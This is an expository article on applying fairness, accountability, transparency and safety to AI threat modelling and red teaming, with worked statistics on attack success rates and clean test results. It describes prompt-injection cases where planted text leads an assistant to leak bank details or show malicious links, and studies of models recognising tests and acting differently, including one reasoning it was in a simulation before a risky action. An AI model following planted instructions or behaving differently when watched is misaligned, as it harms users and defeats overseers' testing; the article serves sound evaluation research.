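# Fairness, accountability, transparency and safety in AI threat modelling and adversarial simulation

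## Threat models, adversarial simulation and the four principles

Threat modelling means describing in advance how a system could cause harm, including who might cause it, how, under what conditions, and who would suffer. The written description is called a threat model. In an adversarial simulation, people or software act out the attacks or misuse described in the threat model to see how the system responds. Most AI practitioners call this red teaming. The red team is the people or AI agents who carry out the simulation, and the target system is the AI model or product being tested, along with its filters, tools and settings.

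Developers cite red teaming as evidence that a product is fit for release, so it matters how they do it. The four principles of fairness, accountability, transparency and safety set a standard for the AI system and also for the red teaming itself, since testers can overlook a minority, suppress a finding, conceal their methods or injure someone.

### Where the practice comes from

The "red" in red teaming goes back to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there to the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and then to the US National Security Agency, whose red teams began probing classified computer systems in the 1980s.

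AI testers took much of their vocabulary from computer security, but not all of its practices. Before a test, security teams agree on rules of engagement, which cover targets, forbidden actions, stop conditions and who must be told what. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on the older practice of cyber red teaming. The AI papers reported no pre-engagement stage, which is when a security team would settle such rules. No cyber paper described a team attacking an AI component. Sinha and colleagues want the two fields to merge, because attackers take the easiest way in, whether through a model or through ordinary software. Their opponents think AI is different enough that a borrowed structure would stifle a young field.

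Cyber red teams have mostly focused on harm to organisations, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. AI red teams that inherit this focus can miss the harm an AI system could do to its users, which matters a great deal for fairness.

### Building a threat model

A threat model has one entry for each route to harm. In each entry, designers record what needs protecting, who might attack or make a mistake, how the harm would come about, under what conditions, and who would suffer.

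What needs protecting depends largely on what the system can access. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore lists the system's privileges in a separate column. An office assistant that can send email and open private company files puts more at risk than a chatbot that can only converse.

Microsoft's scheme is the most fully developed for describing the actor and the path. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's AI red team developed it over more than 80 operations. Each entry records the System, Actor, TTPs (the tactics, techniques and procedures that make up the path), Weakness and Impact. In the paper's example, an assistant summarises a user's email, and a scammer, the Actor, sends a message with a hidden instruction to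 output a malicious link. The Weakness is that language models often cannot tell their operator's instructions from the text they are processing. The Impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with impact, the last element in the scheme, and work backwards, because an exercise that starts from a clever attack may produce a finding unrelated to any real risk. Testers can narrow the search by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot read base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits, is not worth attacking in base64. A given model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

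Conditions are the other factors that determine whether an attacker can use the path, such as how many attempts they get, what they know, and whether a human checks the output.

Neither scheme has a field for who would be harmed. Users must infer the victims from the impact, which works well enough when everyone faces the same risk but badly when one group faces most of it. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), an Alan Turing Institute guide for public-sector teams, includes questions that would fill this gap: whom is the system most likely to affect, which of those groups are most vulnerable, and how might the project hurt them?

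*Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) applies threat modelling from security to responsible AI. It distinguishes harm that a system does to its users from harm that users do to each other through the system. It also distinguishes allocative harm, where people lose resources because of the group they belong to, from representational harm, which reinforces a group's subordination. Galinkin gives the example of malware detection software whose data include the language of the computer on which each program was built. A defender might conclude that Chinese is a warning sign and restrict access to Chinese-language websites. This would harm people who read Chinese and want legitimate pages, without any attacker being involved. Galinkin allows that the benefit may still outweigh the harm, but wants the harm written down before anyone decides.

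The framework assumes, as Galinkin acknowledges, that organisations want to find harms and will work to fix them. In organisations that do not, a good threat model has no effect.

### Attackers and ordinary users

A security threat involves someone who intends to make the system misbehave, whereas ordinary use can cause harm without any such intent. CSET's guide gives an example of each: an attacker tricks an office assistant into emailing out company data, and a member of the public is fined after using a chatbot's false legal advice in court. The technical test may look similar in both cases, but the people testers need to imitate, the meaning of "harmful" and the remedy all differ.

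Microsoft's team imitates both attackers and ordinary users. In one operation, an outdated video component let an attacker reach a system's internal resources, a familiar software bug that had little to do with AI. In another, the team played an average user and asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without mentioning gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user encounters it by accident than when an attacker deliberately produces it, and they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker. A threat model that considers only attackers will therefore miss much of what goes wrong.

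Sources also disagree somewhat about when to write a threat model. Galinkin puts design review first, because a system that hasn't been designed yet has too many possible threats to list usefully, but accepts that some security teams write the threat model first. Majumdar and colleagues want critical questioning from the start of a project, when the team can still ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

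### A benefits assistant in four languages

A hypothetical public agency offers an AI assistant to people with questions about welfare benefits. The assistant answers in English, Polish, Urdu and Somali, and it can read documents that users upload. Three entries from its threat model might look like this. The last row gives the harm criterion, which is the written rule for what counts as a harmful response.

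| | Planted instructions | Wrong deadline | Refusals in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What needs protecting** | Claimants' bank details | The right to appeal | Equal access to advice |
| **Who attacks or errs** | A fraudster | A claimant asking in good faith | A claimant asking in good faith |
| **Path** | The fraudster posts a letter template with hidden text; claimants upload it and the assistant follows the text | The assistant states an appeal period that the law no longer allows | A fraud filter built mainly on English examples treats questions about sending money to relatives abroad as attempted fraud |
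| **Conditions** | The assistant reads uploads; the fraudster has no inside access | The rules changed recently; no adviser checks the answer | The question is in Somali; the agency has no Somali-speaking staff to ask instead |
| **Who suffers** | Anyone who uses the template | Claimants who appeal too late | Somali speakers, who lose payments or break a reporting rule unawares |
| **Harm criterion** | The response asks for bank details or shows the fraudster's link | The response gives a date after the legal deadline | The assistant declines a harmless question that it answers in English |

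The entry on Somali describes an allocative harm to a single language group, which a design team that reads only English would be unlikely to think of. The entry is a conjecture and could be false, so the simulation is used to test it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models for violations in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals and resistance to attack carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in the final training. But they leave open whether this holds for languages with less text to learn from, such as Somali. Refusing a harmful request in Dutch is also a different ability from answering a harmless one in Somali.

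### From an entry to a score

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of an automated simulation. Designers write instructions that tell the attacker what to aim for. The attacker, a person or a model, produces attempts. The target system responds to each attempt, and a judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple classifier or another language model. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so 12 successes in 100 attempts give a rate of 12 per cent. For each run, the team should keep a run record, which is a log of the model version, configuration, instructions, actions and result.

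Testers' instructions translate the threat model into tasks, and they vary widely. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and found that they differ on thirteen dimensions. Some designers ask testers only to make the system behave badly, while others name one risk area and list its subcategories. Some never say what would count as harmful. Time limits range from thirty minutes to two weeks. Feffer and colleagues conclude that whoever writes the instructions largely determines which harms an exercise can find. This is in tension with the goal that *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) attributes to the field, a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". If the threat model has no entry for Somali, testers will get no instructions to cover it, and the final report will contain no Somali failures.

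For the judge's part, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a precise account. They define a threat model for jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to make a system comply with harmful requests, as a triple (*s*, *D*, *C*):

- *s* is the true success criterion, a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 if the response is undesirable and 0 if it is not;
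- *D* is a probability distribution over the harmful requests that matter;
- *C* is the set of conditions, including the attacker's resources and information.

Because a real test has no access to *s* or *D*, it uses a judge, *J*, in place of the criterion and a finite list of prompts in place of the distribution. Testers want to learn about *s* but count the verdicts of *J*, which is often a poor substitute. A bad criterion is still bad if it is precise. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule that classes a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any judge could apply this rule without error, but it has nothing to do with safety.

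Criteria for harm also differ in practice. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) compares well-known test datasets. BeaverTails, which has 30,207 question-and-answer pairs, defines harm in terms of jailbreak success and unsafe output. HarmBench uses a standard list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. Scores from the two measure different things, which is one reason an attack success rate proves less about safety than it appears to.

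The Somali entry goes through the stages without an attack. The testers put 200 harmless questions to the assistant in each language, and a judge who reads that language counts the false refusals, meaning harmless requests that the system declines. If the assistant declines 6 questions each in English, Polish and Urdu and 38 in Somali, the false refusal rate is 3 per cent in English and 19 per cent in Somali. The group gap, the difference between two groups in a measured rate, is then 16 percentage points. The pooled rate over all 800 questions is 7 per cent, and a manager who sees only that figure cannot tell that there is a problem.

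An attack success rate would be misleading. A filter that blocks too much in Somali also blocks attacks, so the assistant would score as safest in the language in which it serves people worst.

### Four principles, each applied twice

Leslie's guide groups fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency together but puts them on different levels. Accountability and transparency govern the procedure from start to finish. Fairness and sustainability are qualities of the system, and they set the standard the procedure is meant to uphold. A project with complete records and a named person in charge of every part can therefore still fail if the system is unfair.

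Leslie sets a minimum threshold for fairness called "discriminatory non-harm", which requires designers and users to ensure that the system does not produce discriminatory or inequitable effects on people. The guide lists several ways to measure fairness and warns that they conflict. The measure closest to the Somali case is parity of false positive rates, which requires that the system not misclassify one group's members more often than another's. A false refusal is this kind of error because it treats a harmless question as harmful.

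Accountability has two parts, answerability and auditability. Answerability means that an identifiable person must justify what the system did, and that the chain of responsibility must be unbroken from design to outcome. Auditability means that builders keep records that let others check their work. Transparency requires that people can explain a result in everyday language to those it affects and justify the process behind it.

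Leslie treats safety as the technical half of sustainability, rather than as one of the four principles, and includes accuracy, reliability, security and robustness in it. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for harmful content such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, and treat security as a separate category. Neither definition is quite broad enough for threat modelling, where safety has to cover both the harm to the claimant given the wrong deadline and the harm to the claimant whose bank details were stolen. Safety in this broader sense is a standard for outcomes, like fairness, but it concerns the amount of harm rather than who bears it.

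Leslie wrote about AI systems, but a red-team exercise also has power over people. Each principle therefore raises one question about the target system and another about the test.

Safety requires testers to look for harm that the assistant could cause and to avoid causing harm themselves. They therefore need containment, the technical and organisational measures that keep a simulation away from real systems and people. Developers reported containment failures more than once in 2026. Testers also need care, because they may read disturbing material all day. Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting their exposure and offering recovery services.

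Fairness in the exercise concerns both what it covers and who judges the results. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing remains confined to English. A team that tests the benefits assistant only in English cannot find a gap between language groups, whatever the assistant does. Leslie's division becomes less clear when fairness is applied to the test itself, because choosing who writes the harm criterion is a procedural decision that also determines whose injuries count.

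Accountability requires somebody at the agency to answer for the wrong deadline and somebody to answer for what becomes of the finding. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to develop mitigations. This division of labour is sensible, but a finding can get lost in the handover. Majumdar and colleagues call an exercise "performative" when no one tracks, ranks and fixes the problems and checks the fixes. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) had raised a similar suspicion in its subtitle, which asks whether the practice is a silver bullet or "security theater". One partial remedy is an independent evaluator, a tester whom the developer does not employ and who can report findings without its approval. Such evaluators may need a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. In some places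 the law imposes further duties.

Transparency depends on whether a claimant can find out why the assistant declined to answer, and whether an outsider can find out how the agency tested it. Feffer and colleagues argue that results cannot be interpreted without the instructions that produced them. Some teams withhold their instructions to keep them from people who would misuse them, which is a respectable reason but still leaves outsiders without that information.

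The table turns the principles into requirements. Its last column gives the cheapest way to look compliant, which is probably also the commonest.

| Principle | What it requires of the threat model | What it requires of the simulation | Evidence of compliance | Commonest way to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fairness** | Entries that name the groups who would bear each harm, written with their help | The same requests for every group, one harm criterion, and judges who know the language and setting | Rates and counts for each group, with a check of the judge's errors in each | Publish a single pooled rate |
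| **Accountability** | A named owner for each entry, with authority to order a fix or delay a release | Rules of engagement, run records, and delivery of each finding to its owner | A dated log of findings, decisions, fixes and retests | Hold the exercise, file the report and oblige nobody to act |
| **Transparency** | A statement of assumptions, exclusions and harm criteria | Disclosure of instructions, model version, settings and judge, or a stated reason for withholding them | Documents from which an outsider could repeat or dispute the result | Publish the success rate without the method |
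| **Safety** | Entries for attackers and for ordinary users, and for harm that the test itself could do | Realistic attempts inside tested containment, with stop conditions and support for testers | Weaknesses found, fixed and retested; records of containment checks and of harm to testers | Try weak attacks and present the low success rate as proof |

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether anyone meets these requirements, and each supports different conclusions. Formal analysis can establish without new tests that a score does not support a certain conclusion, provided its assumptions hold. A controlled experiment is needed to learn whether the wording of instructions or the choice of judge changes a result, and its findings are most secure for the models and tasks it included. Comparisons between groups can reveal a gap but seldom explain it. Interviews and surveys of testers reveal pressures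 and injuries that no score records, though the people who agree to talk may not be typical. Reviews of published reports measure what developers disclose, which may be more or less than what they did. An incident report proves that a failure can happen but gives almost no information about how often. Audit rules and statutes show what somebody has demanded, but whether organisations comply is a separate question and usually harder to answer.

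## Formal analysis: what a safety test result can prove

An attack success rate describes one exercise on one set of prompts, but developers use it to support broader claims, such as that a new version is safer than the last. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this inference to one in medicine. If 65 per cent of patients on a new drug live for three years, against 40 per cent on the old one, nobody disputes the numbers for those patients. To conclude that the new drug is better, a doctor also has to decide whether the result will hold for future patients and whether three-year survival is the right measure.

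In AI testing, the threat model defines the equivalent of the patient population. Once a team has fixed the criterion *s*, the distribution *D* and the conditions *C*, a request drawn from *D* has a true probability *α* of succeeding under those conditions. The attack success rate is an estimate of *α*. If two teams use different threat models, they are estimating different probabilities, so their results are not comparable even if both estimates are perfect.

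### Comparing two rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two rates. Conceptual coherence requires the underlying probabilities to be worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail this condition. Measurement validity requires each rate to be a sound measurement of the probability it represents.

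Teams can break coherence just by counting tries differently. Suppose each try at a harmful request has a 2 per cent chance of success. The chance that 50 independent tries all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. A team that counts the request as a success if any of 50 tries works will therefore report about 64 per cent, while a team that tries once will report 2 per cent for the same system.

Readers also can't convert between the one-try and best-of-50 rates. The 64 per cent figure holds only if every request has the same 2 per cent chance of succeeding on each try. If 2 per cent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, both rates are 2 per cent. The true best-of-50 rate could be anywhere from 2 to 64 per cent.

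Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this problem. The paper that introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 89 per cent on a Llama 2 model, against 31 per cent for a rival method. But the 89 per cent came from sampling 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and scoring the most promising one, while the rival method got a single response. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success per try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

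When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment, the one-try success rate stayed near 20 per cent under almost every setting. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, which controls how random the responses are, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of none. They also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83 per cent of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent, though with a different judge.

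Either way of counting can be right, depending on the threat. A fraudster attacking the benefits assistant can try many times, so a best-of-50 rate suits that entry in the threat model. A claimant asks about a deadline once and acts on the answer, so a single-try rate fits that case. The conditions *C* should specify the number of tries before anyone runs the test.

A test can be invalid because of its prompts or its judge. One of those 160 supposedly harmful requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the "political activities" category against OpenAI's usage policy. They found that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not in the other two. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a system is dangerous.

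The effect of a judge's mistakes follows from a short formula. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the true successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, then on average

reported rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

Suppose two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50 per cent, and a judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. On system A, the judge catches 76 per cent of true successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failures, which gives a reported rate of 46 per cent. On system B, it catches 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 30 per cent of failures, which gives a reported rate of 60 per cent. System B looks 14 points worse, although the two are equally safe. Using the same judge for both systems is a common reassurance, but the formula shows that it does not guarantee comparable rates. Only experiments can show how badly real judges err.

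None of this applies to red teaming that aims only to find examples. One verified leak of a claimant's bank details proves that such a leak can happen, however many tests were run.

### No failures in *n* trials

Release decisions often depend on a simpler result, in which testers tried many times and nothing went wrong. Suppose the agency's testers ask the benefits assistant *n* questions about appeal deadlines and it never gives a wrong date. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

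(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the error rate were higher than this, the testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

The upper limit is 0.6 per cent with 500 clean trials and 0.15 per cent with 2,000. If 100,000 claimants a year ask about deadlines, the smaller test is consistent with up to 600 wrong answers a year and the larger one with up to 150. The true number may be zero, but neither test can establish that.

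Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this rule to a 1983 paper by two medical statisticians, Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and builds on it to ask how much a clean result should change anyone's mind.

### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the system has an elevated harm rate, *p*ᵤ. Under the second, it has an acceptable rate, *p*ₛ, which Kaur usually sets at half of *p*ᵤ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of seeing it if the risk is elevated, divided by the probability of seeing it if the risk is acceptable:

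Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the odds after the test result. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the elevated rate is 1 per cent, the ratio is about 0.07, and someone who began at even odds should lower the probability of elevated risk to about 7 per cent. If the elevated rate is 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability should fall only to about 44 per cent. The same test provides very little evidence in the second case because a system that fails once in a thousand tries has a 59 per cent chance of getting through all 520 prompts without a failure.

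Kaur then inverts the formula to get the number of prompts a team needs. Each column heading is the elevated harm rate, and the acceptable rate is half that rate.

| What a clean result should achieve | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance that a system with the elevated rate passes below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
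| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The choice of row depends on the stakes. In Kaur's decision rule, the required ratio is 1/(*L* × *O*), where *O* is the prior odds of elevated risk and *L* is the harm from releasing an unsafe system divided by the harm from a needless delay. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as harmful as a needless delay needs the bottom row.

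Every cell in the last column is above 100,000, which Kaur takes as the largest feasible benchmark size. At that size, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm falls below this rate, since the true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

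One of Kaur's corollaries is that, when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. At a 1 per cent rate with 520 prompts, it is 1.4 times as strong. This is easy to misread because a single failure is also evidence for the safer hypothesis, as Kaur acknowledges. A system with a 1 per cent rate should fail about five times in 520 tries, and a system with half that rate two or three times. One reproducible failure nearly proves that a system can produce the harmful output, but no feasible number of clean trials comes as close to proving that it can't.

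### Attacks that succeed against everything

Kaur extends the argument from fixed lists of prompts to any test procedure, including attacks by skilled humans. Let *q*₁ be the rate at which the procedure elicits harm from an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the rate at which it elicits harm from a safe one. If one attempt elicits no harm, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, this ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A single failed campaign therefore divides the odds of danger by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. With *q*₁ = *q*₀ = 0.9, the attack usually succeeds, but the ratio is 1 for both a failure (0.1/0.1) and a success (0.9/0.9), so neither result changes the odds.

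A red team that reports only its success rate therefore leaves out half of what readers need. Testers can estimate *q*₁ by running the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable, though an upper limit on *q*₀ is enough for a cautious calculation. The values 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrations, and nobody has shown that a real red team distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones that well.

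An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. An independent trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting each message as a separate trial.

### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied the calculations to eight public suites, assuming the same harm rates for each. Seven have at least the 299 prompts that the 5 per cent standard requires at a harm rate of 1 per cent. None has the 2,995 required at 0.1 per cent; the largest has 2,100.

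The suites are worse at comparing two models than at putting an upper limit on the harm rate of one. Kaur simulated a test of whether a new model had halved a 1 per cent harm rate. The chance of detecting a real improvement was 15 per cent for the smallest suite, XSTest, 23 per cent for AdvBench and 59 per cent for the largest, SafetyBench. An 80 per cent chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Developers who use a few hundred prompts to claim that a new version is safer are therefore making a claim that is harder to support than a limit on one model's harm rate. Comparisons between groups of users also suffer from having too few prompts.

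The audit measures only the size of the suites. Kaur didn't run them on any model, and they don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test for needless refusals, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur admits that putting them on one scale is a simplification, but argues that it is justified because developers cite all of them to support the same kind of claim.

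### Where the argument is weakest

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, but the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and readers can check the figures above with a calculator. The assumptions are more open to doubt than the mathematics.

One assumption is that trials are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per family and *ρ* is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts of AdvBench would be equivalent to about 153 independent prompts. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide, but clustering certainly makes a clean result weaker evidence.

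Repeated sampling raises a related problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640. The card didn't give the number of bad responses, which is the number that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

Kaur also assumes a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge who counts borderline answers as harmful raises the measured rate and may move a harm out of the hopeless region. This is legitimate only if the borderline answers are early signs of the harm in question. Otherwise, the team has precisely measured something other than that harm.

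A clean result on test prompts implies nothing about real use unless those prompts resemble real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other at least three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, and real attackers may write prompts much like those in the benchmarks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

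The ceiling of 100,000 trials is probably the easiest assumption to attack. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, more than three million per model. When tested on only its most predictable response to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. This shows how much a one-response test can miss, although the samples are not three million independent trials in Kaur's sense, because they come from only 313 requests.

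Angell and colleagues also reduced the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to give each of those answers. Then 50 harmful answers in 500 samples give an estimated rate for the original model of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In their experiments, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about this size. Ruling out such a rate at the 5 per cent standard by testing the original model would take about 30,000 trials with no harmful answers.

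This weakens the advice that follows from Kaur's theorem, though not the theorem itself, which concerns clean results from ordinary sampling. Testers who have the model's weights can learn about rare failures from its behaviour without an enormous benchmark, but outside evaluators usually don't have the weights. The method also treats the judge's verdicts as correct, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on small models answering single questions. The method estimates the risk of one request at a time, and harmless-looking rewording can change that risk enormously. Paraphrasing one request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated risk from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

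Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift their sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to end badly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from particle simulation. If such methods work on large deployed systems, Kaur's boundary will matter mainly to people who can only send prompts and read replies.

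### Models that recognise a test

All the calculations so far assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Each model was scored by how reliably it rated a test transcript as more test-like than a real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest in that family.

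Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, and a model that can may still behave the same in one. They point out that recognition could bias a test result in either direction. A model might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of recognising the test and behaving perfectly throughout, and a safe model never fails. However many prompts the testers use, an unsafe model still has at least a 20 per cent chance of a clean record. The likelihood ratio therefore can't fall below 0.2, and someone who began at even odds can't get the probability that the model is unsafe below about 17 per cent. Kaur argues more generally that if one decision by the model governs all its answers, the answers are no longer separate pieces of evidence. A positive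 control won't reveal the problem if the control behaves naturally and the target doesn't.

How often models actually do this is less clear. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that all 20 models tested became less willing to start a war when told that the question was an alignment test, though few real tests are labelled so plainly. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests to 35 open models with various framings. On average, the models complied with 18 per cent of the plain requests, 13 per cent when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12 per cent when told that the situation was real.

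These averages don't support Nayan and colleagues' description of benchmark scores as optimistic. Telling models that the stakes were real made them slightly more cautious than telling them about a grader. Individual models varied widely, and one complied 30 points more often when the request was framed as hypothetical. Models better at spotting tests tended to resist framing less, with a correlation of −0.79, but none of the other 14 correlations between the study's measures was significant. Some of the apparent ability to spot tests was familiarity with the format of benchmark questions. Once Nayan and colleagues separated format from purpose, the best open model scored only 0.62.

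*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, also found mixed evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the others. But the study found no systematic effect of such mentions on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, guessed that the testers wanted it to complete a risky pour, and did so.

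Testers who search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested will miss cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activations of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversation better than chance. At least 94 per cent of each model's outputs on test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs would show it. Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant and "not always verbalized".

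Researchers who can see inside a model can suppress its internal signal of test awareness and repeat the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with misuse, according to an extract quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The ordinary tests may therefore have overstated the model's safety. Suspecting a test may also be part of how the model recognises a malicious request, in which case the suspicion would protect real users too. For a later model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that signs of awareness had "only modest behavioral effects".

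The evidence so far justifies limiting how much confidence we place in test results, but not discarding them. How strict that limit should be is unknown for most models. At least one outside evaluator, according to Heidari and colleagues, declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### What a safety claim should state

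A developer who cites a clean result should state the harm rate the test was meant to rule out, the number of independent trials, the conditions, and the standard of evidence. The conditions include the source of the prompts, the number of tries allowed per request, the model version and the judge. Kaur's reporting template also includes the correlation between related prompts, the effective number of trials after correcting for it, and the procedure's success rate on a positive control. Testers already have most of this information, but the positive control may need extra work.

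For the benefits assistant, "our red team found no wrong deadlines" is too vague to check. The agency could say that it asked the current version 2,000 separately written questions about appeals, in English, once each, and that a benefits lawyer found no wrong deadlines in the answers. It could add that the error rate for questions of this kind is therefore below 0.15 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, against the limit of 0.2 per cent it set beforehand. It should also say that it hasn't tested Polish, Urdu or Somali, and that it doesn't know whether the assistant can tell a tester's question from a claimant's.

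## Controlled experiments: how instructions and scoring change the result

An attack success rate depends on both the system and the exercise, and formal analysis can't show how much each contributes. Experimenters can find out by changing one part of the exercise, such as the instructions or the judge, while keeping the target system fixed. If the rate changes, readers need to know about that part to interpret the number.

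### Rewriting the instructions

Feffer and colleagues catalogued thirteen ways in which instructions vary across 228 exercises and methods, then ran an experiment to see whether the variation matters. They began with instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). All five addressed human testers. Instructions for software attackers are harder to rewrite one feature at a time, because designers fit them closely to the surrounding program. Human testers often get a list of forbidden actions, while software attackers are commonly told that no ethical or legal limits apply.

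A language model rewrote each of five instruction templates to target three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 instruction sets. The harms were physical harm, psychological harm, and harm to autonomy, meaning people's control over their decisions, identity and output. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the most specific added instructions for making the poison ricin.

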